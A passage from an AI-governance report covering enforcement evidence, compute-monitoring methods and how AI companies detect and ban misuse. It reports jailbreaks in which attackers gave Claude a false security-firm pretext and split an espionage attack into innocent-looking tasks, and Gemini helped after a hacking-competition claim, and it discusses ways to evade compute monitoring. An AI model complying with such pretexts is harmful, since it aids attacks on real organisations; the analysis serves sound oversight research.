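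These estimates are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trials because regulators did not assign the fines at random. A new governor who wanted stricter enforcement, for example, might have led regulators to issue a fine and mills to take more care. Shimshack and Ward control for differences between states and mills and for the trend over time, but with only 24 fines in eight jurisdictions, it is hard to separate the effect of a fine from such causes. The two-thirds reduction also starts from a low level, since only about 2% of mills were in violation in an average month.

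Another possible weakness is that the mills measured their own pollution, so a mill that feared a fine might have falsified its report instead of cleaning up. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector on site and found no sign of this. They point out that employees who lied in these reports risked prison, whereas the company paid the fines for pollution. In Gujarat, by contrast, penalties for false reports existed but auditors had little reason to fear them. A law that relies on AI developers to report their own test results could use the arrangement the mills faced, with a moderate fine on the company for failing a safety duty and personal liability for employees who lie about it.

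The spillover is promising for AI. Each authority supervised about nine of the mills on average, roughly the number of frontier developers in the United States. Developers follow each other closely and would notice if a regulator fined one of them. But the mills all had numerical limits on the same pollutants, so when one was fined, the others knew exactly what to avoid. If a regulator fines an AI developer for "inadequate" risk assessment without explaining what was missing, the developer's rivals will learn that the regulator is willing to act, but not what they should change.

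### When a small fine makes things worse

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) describe a case where a penalty increased the behaviour it was meant to stop. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks, they only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late, while the other four continued as before.

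| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Late pick-ups doubled at the centres with the fine and did not fall when it ended after 12 weeks. A popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for it. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not depend on guilt. The contract had said nothing about lateness, so parents could imagine that a centre might eventually expel a child whose parents were often late. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it was removed.

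The result comes from only ten centres, and later work has not always reproduced it. In online surveys that described the same situation, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports a real case with the opposite outcome. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. The figures compare one year with the next, so they cannot show which of these features helped or whether something else changed.

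Companies may not feel guilt as parents do, but they also learn from a fine how far an enforcer will go. This helps explain why fines had different effects on day-care parents and paper mills. After a $48,000 fine, other mills learned that a regulator they had thought passive would act, but they didn't know what it might do next. The 10-shekel fine removed parents' fear of a worse penalty. A regulator whose first sanction against an AI developer is small can keep it from being treated as the price of a breach by making clear that a repeated breach may lead to a much larger fine or an order to stop.

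### Banks that watch their customers

Rules against money laundering are the largest example of governments making private companies watch their customers. A bank has to identify its customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones, and the authorities can fine it if it doesn't. Know-your-customer rules would give cloud companies a similar duty, and a law could also require AI companies to check users' requests for misuse.

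Anti-money laundering policy has a discouraging record if judged by the money recovered. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals. Estimates of criminal income are rough, but even if the authorities recovered ten times as much as Pol estimated, compliance would still cost more than ten times the amount recovered.

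However, recovered money is an incomplete measure of success. It does not count schemes that criminals gave up because they could not bank the proceeds, or convictions that relied on bank records. Nobody knows how large these benefits are, so Pol's comparison does not establish that the rules do more harm than good. But it shows that governments can impose a very expensive monitoring system worldwide without finding out whether it reduces crime.

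A bank also has poor incentives to monitor well. Like the auditors in Gujarat, it earns money from those it monitors, which gives it a reason to look away. But the threat of a fine for missing a criminal encourages it to report anything unusual, because a needless report does it little harm. Investigators then have to find the serious cases among many harmless ones. An AI company that faced fines only for missing dangerous users would have the same reason to over-report.

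AI companies have one advantage over banks. A bank sees a payment but often not the crime behind it, whereas a company that runs a model can see a request for help in making a weapon and refuse it at once. Cloud companies are more like banks, because they may know that a customer has rented 10,000 chips without knowing what the customer is training.

### The threat of data-protection fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied from May 2018 and allowed fines of up to 4% of a large company's worldwide turnover. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined how more than 27,000 popular websites responded. It counted the outside technology companies each site used, for example to show advertisements or measure its audience, because many of these companies collect visitors' personal data.

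In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of such companies for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Regulators had not yet imposed any large fines under the law, so websites were responding to the threat of fines. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, and only the use of advertising companies, the group that regulators were examining most closely, was still lower.

One interpretation is that website owners prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when they saw little of it. The study cannot prove this, because it has no randomly chosen group of websites outside the law, and it measures the response to a new law rather than to an actual fine. The number of outside companies is also only a rough measure of how much privacy people lost. Still, the AI Act also relies on fines set as a share of turnover, so the same pattern could occur there. Compliance may rise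 around a deadline and then fall unless the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, keeps checking.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gujarat's regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants, so it could try a new system on some of them and compare the results. There are too few frontier AI developers for a similar trial to separate the effect of a rule from ordinary differences between companies. Assigning auditors at random also offers less protection when an auditor can expect to meet the same few companies again, perhaps as a future employer.

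The harm also differs. Water pollution usually accumulates over many small breaches, so cutting violations by two thirds prevents a good deal of damage. If a single breach could release a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the remaining third of violations might matter more than the reduction. Gujarat's regulator could also wait for a very high pollution reading before threatening to close a plant. If the harm is irreversible, a regulator that waits for it will act too late, which is another reason to penalise risky conduct itself.

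AI is also harder to monitor because models change quickly. The American mills had to control the same two pollutants throughout the nine-year study, while a test of an AI model can become outdated within months. In Gujarat, half of the repeat measurements took place more than ten days after the auditor's visit. An AI developer could have altered its model by then, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested for any repeat test.

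Finally, all the pollution studies depended on quantities that a second team could measure again. A second team could also check some facts about AI development, such as how much compute a training run used and whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether a model would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. If a second team repeated an auditor's test and got the same result, a regulator would know that the auditor had reported it honestly, but the test might still miss the danger.

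## What can outsiders observe while an AI model is being built?

Most proposals for monitoring AI development focus on compute because chips can be counted and withheld. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity.

Having so few suppliers also makes monitoring easier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A government that wants to count new chips therefore has only a few factories to watch.

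Compute is only a rough guide to danger, however. An inspector who knows that a training run took 10²⁶ operations still doesn't know what the model can do. Laws therefore tend to use a compute threshold to pick out models for closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider then has to assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents.

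### From a threshold to chips and days

The methods below depend on how large and how long a training run has to be, so it helps to convert a threshold into chips and days. Take 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in training). Assume that the developer uses Nvidia's H100 chip at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the chips achieve 40% of this on average because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip then completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and the run takes

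10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The table divides this among clusters of different sizes. The power figures are scaled from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days |
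| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7.9 years | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 7.9 years |

A developer that wants to reach 10²⁶ operations within three months needs about 32,000 of these chips. The result depends on the assumed utilisation and chip speed. At 30% utilisation, the 10,000-chip cluster would need 386 days, and at 50% it would need 231. Chips that are four times as fast would cut every time in the table by three quarters, so if legislators replaced the threshold with a fixed number of chips, that number would become outdated as chips improved.

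### Tracking chips from the factory

A chip register gives each advanced chip an identity number and records its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. It shows who has enough chips for a large training run, but not how they use them. It also misses chips sold before it began, unless their owners declare them.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million may be unaccounted for. On the assumptions above, a million H100s in one place would reach 10²⁶ operations in three days. They would draw about as much power as a large power station produces, so a hidden site of that size is unlikely.

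Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The ratings are "currently deployable" (working systems or prototypes exist), "near-term" (engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research), "requires R&D" (it is plausible but has no working prototype), and "speculative" (nobody has a clear way to build it). Ansari rates a chip register as near-term and searching customs data for suspicious flows of chips as currently deployable.

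The United States now collects some of the data that a register would hold. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to American-headquartered companies there are exempt if monthly reports are filed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its computing performance and the quantity. The reports cover only new shipments to these five countries, so they leave out chips that stay in the United States, where much frontier training takes place.

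### What cloud companies know about their customers

Cloud companies already record, for billing, which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari says these records could be used for monitoring now. Software can also use such data to distinguish AI training from other work without reading the customer's code. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

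Through know-your-customer checks, a provider also learns the customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. It can then add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. In the example above, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 35 million. But a provider can't see work done on chips that a developer owns, and if a customer divides its work among several providers, each sees only its own share. A regulator can close part of this gap by requiring providers to report to one office that combines their figures by parent company.

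Ansari rated these checks near-term in April 2026, and the November rule has given exporters a strong reason to demand them. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the authorities presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that keeps its customers secret may therefore struggle to buy chips.

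Under the assumptions above, 750 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, so the rule covers customers with far less computing power than frontier developers. But its purpose is to keep computing power from certain countries, not to make training safer. Whether the rule applies depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, with an exemption for recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show people. A regulator concerned with safety would also need to know what the customer is training.

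### Reports of training runs

A law can require developers to declare their large training runs. A declaration can include facts that no satellite or electricity meter would reveal, such as the purpose of the run, the planned safety tests and the results so far. Ansari rates such reporting as deployable now. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, showed that governments could administer such a requirement.

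The information comes from the party under scrutiny, which is an obvious weakness. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures supplied by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect undeclared runs. Even so, inspectors can compare a declaration with billing records and electricity use. A declaration also simplifies enforcement, because a regulator may find it easier to prove that a developer lied about the size of a run than that it managed the risks badly.

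### Electricity use and satellite images

Large data centres have visible cooling equipment and use a lot of electricity around the clock. Outsiders can look for them by satellite without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level.

The difference comes from cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. A whole facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the facility. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.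 They also warn that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ than one of 10²⁵. In the table above, a cluster of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites detect reliably, would take 289 days to reach the higher threshold. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could reach the lower threshold in the same time.

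Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 MW, but the load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for finding large sites and near-term for identifying AI work, which also requires other evidence. No published study has measured how often it raises false alarms. Governments can also ask operators directly. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

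### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips, compare serial numbers with a register, read the meters and question the staff. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now because it needs no new technology. But it takes a lot of labour and reveals little about what happens between visits. Inspectors also need access to records and software, because a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

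Audits also work better when they are a surprise. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress meant to stop the diversion of exported AI chips, would let the Commerce Department choose from several ways of checking on them. In the March 2026 text, these included "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows the date can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the objection is sound. Random visits or very short notice would address it.

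### Functions built into chips

Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server can help to establish where the chip is. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down its position. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

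In March 2026 an American semiconductor industry group called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, later said that staff at Nvidia, a member of the group, had told him privately that they could do it, though he had nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But on 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. This makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible.

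Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the chips to Nvidia. On newer chips it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia has not announced a start date for the requirement or any penalties for ignoring it.

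The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location tracking or stock-checking for exported chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Even if the act passes, knowing a chip's location would not show who is using it over the internet or what it is computing.

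Outsiders could use other chip functions to answer that last question. H100s already count the operations they perform, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. Chips could also sign certificates that record which code and data produced a model. Ansari rates both ideas as requiring R&D. The certificates depend on security features that did not yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

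Existing chips may also not be secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

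### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

Much of this research began with Shavit's 2023 proposal for snapshots and training records, outlined earlier. It adapts proof-of-learning, a technique published in 2021, for regulators. The chips compute a short digital fingerprint of each snapshot, so the developer can't alter the snapshot later without someone noticing. An inspector then reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training with the recorded code and data to see whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. The results only need to match approximately, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time.

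Inspectors can check a training run by rerunning a random sample of it instead of the whole thing. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 5% of them. An inspector who reruns 60 random stretches has a 95% chance of including at least one false one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This takes 0.6% of the original compute, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s. The method is much less likely to catch small violations. If only 0.1% of the stretches are false, the same check has a 6% chance of finding one.

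It also assumes that a falsified part of the training record will fail when the inspector reruns it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might forge a record that passes, and that inspectors would need further tests to detect this. If the developer never declares a training run, inspectors have no record of it to sample. Ansari rates the method as requiring R&D, and Shavit himself left the design of a secure and efficient version to later research. Inspectors could do the rerun on computers that both sides trust, which would help protect the developer's business secrets.

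### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues consider how these methods could work together when one government does not trust another. They divide the problem into four tasks: confirming that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that cheats will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation through each of three tasks but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the overall chance of detection is close to 20%, and better checks in known data centres would hardly raise it.

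The paper proposes six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks on its own.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security functions in AI chips | The code and data that a chip used | Current chips may be insecure and expensive to replace |
| Devices that tap the network | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
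| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Whether chips did more work than the developer declared | Small jobs can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know about a violation | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, messages and plans | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

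Each layer combines several methods. For example, power sensors can show that 10,000 chips were busy for 100 days. If rerunning samples of the declared training confirms that it needed only 60 of those days, the developer has to explain the other 40. Sensors can't measure a data centre that nobody knows about, so the same layer also uses chip tracking, from the factory onwards, to find such sites.

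Independent layers of monitoring are harder to evade because a developer has to defeat them all. A software flaw that lets a developer falsify a chip's records would not affect a separate power meter or what an engineer might tell an inspector. If each of three layers has a 50% chance of detecting a particular violation and they fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5%. That chance would be lower if one event could defeat several layers at once, for example if the same people controlled both the meters and the staff interviews.

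This design has not been implemented. Baker and colleagues suggest a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work.

### Where the ratings differ

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *How to Catch a GPU* examine different weaknesses. Ansari assesses whether each of 20 mechanisms works today. Eight can be deployed now in at least one version, but only one of these, physical inspection, can verify an actor's claims. Most of the mechanisms that rival states would need for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters and proof of training, still require R&D.

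Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a method would still work if a smaller facility were enough to break the rules. They expect authorities to be able to control known data centres, because inspectors can have the power cut if they remain in doubt, and to track new chips as long as so few factories make them. Hidden facilities are the weak point because smaller ones are harder to find. Of the eight proposals for international agreements they examined, two contain no measures for finding hidden facilities.

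The two papers therefore disagree about how much the missing chip technology matters. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors, cameras, power measurements and, if necessary, a complete shutdown could control known sites without it. But their scheme requires every relevant chip to be in a monitored facility, which goes far beyond any of the laws described here, and their analysis omits legal and political resistance. Ansari's ratings are a better guide for a national regulator that supervises a few known companies. Such a regulator can start with billing records, mandatory reports and inspections, which are all available now.

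### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. According to the estimates cited earlier, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years from now. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to identify reliably, could perform that many operations in 322 days. At the fastest rate, after one year of progress, the same cluster would need 48 days.

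Developers can also add abilities in ways that a count of training compute largely misses. They can train a small model to imitate a larger one, fine-tune a finished model (which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute), or let it compute for longer before it answers. Training methods that need little communication between chips also make monitoring harder, because they let developers spread a training run across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have used these methods for models with up to 10 billion parameters, though it is unclear whether they can keep up with the frontier.

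Regulators could revise the threshold regularly. The AI Act allows this but has no formula for automatic updates. There may be reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ for this reason. A higher threshold would keep the number of regulated companies manageable. But as algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same dangerous ability, so a regulator that wants to keep covering that ability would have to lower the threshold, which would also bring many harmless models under regulation.

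A law could instead apply to models that show dangerous abilities in tests. This is closer to what legislators care about, but it requires reliable tests and, as noted earlier, gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A law could also use both triggers, with a compute threshold determining which developers have to run the tests and the results determining what else they must do. It would still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

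A trigger based on a company's yearly spending, such as the $1 billion that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, avoids some of these problems. It can cover spending on experiments, fine-tuning and running models as well as the main training run, and accountants already know how to audit spending. But it still fails if a small company can build something dangerous cheaply.

Baker and colleagues accept that no rule based on compute can permanently prevent a particular ability from spreading. They would use monitoring to examine the newest models while only a few developers can build them, so that others have time to prepare defences. If those preparations take longer than expected, governments could slow the growth of computing power by restricting chip production, which Baker and colleagues describe as costly.

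## How is misuse by users detected and punished?

The company that runs a finished model can find out what people do with it, because every request passes through the company's servers. Chip counts and power readings cannot show this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write rules for their users, look for breaches and choose the penalty, usually without involving a court or regulator.

### From a flagged message to a ban

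OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful content. Others compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. When a system flags something, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look at the account's behaviour over time, because a message that seems harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and users can appeal.

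OpenAI also uses milder penalties. If someone asks ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), ChatGPT ends the conversation and shows a warning. OpenAI may also suspend the account temporarily, and repeat offenders risk permanent closure after a separate review, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a similar approach to violence. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

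Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total includes bans for any breach of Anthropic's terms, such as using Claude from a country where it is not offered, so it does not show how many of the banned users were dangerous. Over the same six months, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, which is 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because many people who lose an account by mistake may open another or move to a competitor instead of appealing, and the company that imposed the ban also judges the appeal.

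Investigators examine the most serious cases by hand. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team gets leads from its own detection tools, outside partners and public sources, tries to establish who is behind the activity, and then bans the accounts. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to reconstruct the attackers' methods. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

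### A spying campaign run through Claude

Anthropic made the best-known case public in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September its staff noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. Over about ten days they worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and warned the organisations under attack. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

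The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

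The attackers got into only a few of the targets. Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

The case shows why companies look at whole accounts. A filter that judges each request separately can't easily tell a security test from a real attack, because both involve the same technical steps. Google described a similar problem that month in its *AI Threat Tracker*. Gemini refused to help a China-linked user find weaknesses in a system, but gave useful advice once the user claimed to be in a hacking competition. In the Claude campaign, the pace of the requests was more revealing than their wording, because the operators sent thousands of them, often several per second, which no human tester could do by hand.

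Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Independent security researchers complained that the company had not published technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let others check its claims or search their own networks. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, does include such traces.

### What banned users had achieved, and whether they came back

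Some operations had achieved almost nothing when OpenAI stopped them. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media comments about American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts attracted little or no visible reaction. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The company judged that AI was making existing schemes faster without giving attackers new abilities.

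The hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 report are more serious. A Russian spying group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) checked whether antivirus products recognised its malware and rewrote the code until the products no longer detected it. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Anthropic eventually cut off these users, but by then they had already taken much of the data.

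The same report says that the method used in the November 2025 campaign has since spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it. The ban therefore interrupted one group's work but did not stop others from adopting its method.

Bans also fail to keep people out for good. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and the operators in its June 2026 report got around this with VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. OpenAI's October 2025 report covers a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban. In the formula for the expected penalty, the probability of being caught (p) may be high, but the penalty (F) is tiny if a scammer can replace his account within an hour with a $20 subscription. A ban deters people who value their account, such as a programmer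 with years of work in it, far more than someone who opened one last week to commit a crime.

Attackers can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some use different models at different stages of an operation. It helps when companies share information about such attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how OpenAI found a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, then passed further leads to other companies and the authorities.

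Criminal punishment would be much harsher for offenders, but police must be able to identify and reach the suspect. Hackers who work for the Russian or Chinese state are unlikely ever to appear in a Western court. Most of the known arrests that followed a report from an AI company were of individuals who threatened violence using accounts that could be traced to their homes.

None of this shows how much misuse the companies miss, because a company can only publish the cases it has found. Anthropic also says that its published cases are the most notable ones and not typical.

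### Why most flags would be wrong

Automatic punishment would be cheaper and faster than human review. But malicious users are rare, so even a very accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, 1 in 100,000 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It would flag about 12,000 malicious users and 1.2 million innocent ones.

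| | Malicious users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,000 | 1,199,988,000 |
| Flagged | 11,880 | 1,199,988 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 1,198,788,012 |

The detector flags about 1.21 million people, but only 11,880 of them, or about 1%, are malicious. If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban about 100 innocent users for each malicious one.

The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the share of malicious users caught. If a detector caught every malicious user but had the same false-alarm rate, only 1% of its flags would be correct. It could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million if 90% of its flags were to be correct.

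False alarms can be reduced. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child abuse that flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. The same improvement would raise the share of correct flags in the example from 1% to just under 2%.

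A second check of the flagged users helps more. Suppose it keeps the flags on 95% of the malicious users and clears 99% of the harmless ones. About 11,300 malicious and 12,000 harmless users would remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags would be right. But the second check has to use different evidence from the first, because if both react to the word "bomb", the second will repeat the first one's mistakes. People could do this check, but if each flag took five minutes, the company would need about 2,900 full-time reviewers.

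If false flags fell at random each week, about 5% of harmless users, or 60 million people, would receive at least one within a year. In practice, they would fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as crime novelists and security researchers.

An automatic flag therefore justifies only a response that does little harm if the flag is wrong. Refusing a request or ending a chat delays an innocent user by a few minutes. A permanent ban can cut someone off from tools they need for work, and a police visit can be frightening or dangerous, so a person should look at the evidence before either happens. Known illegal images are an exception, because a match with a known image's digital fingerprint is rarely a coincidence.

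### When a company should call the police

US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. For threats of violence, AI companies largely apply their own criteria.

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Reviewers don't need to find all of a named target, a method and a date, because people who plan violence may not type out all three. In 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police for privacy reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

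A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 raised the question of whether OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police was too high. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* recounts that OpenAI's safety team had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence months earlier but had not told the police, because it judged that the conversations fell below that threshold. OpenAI had banned the account in June 2025, but after the attack it found that the shooter had opened a second one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

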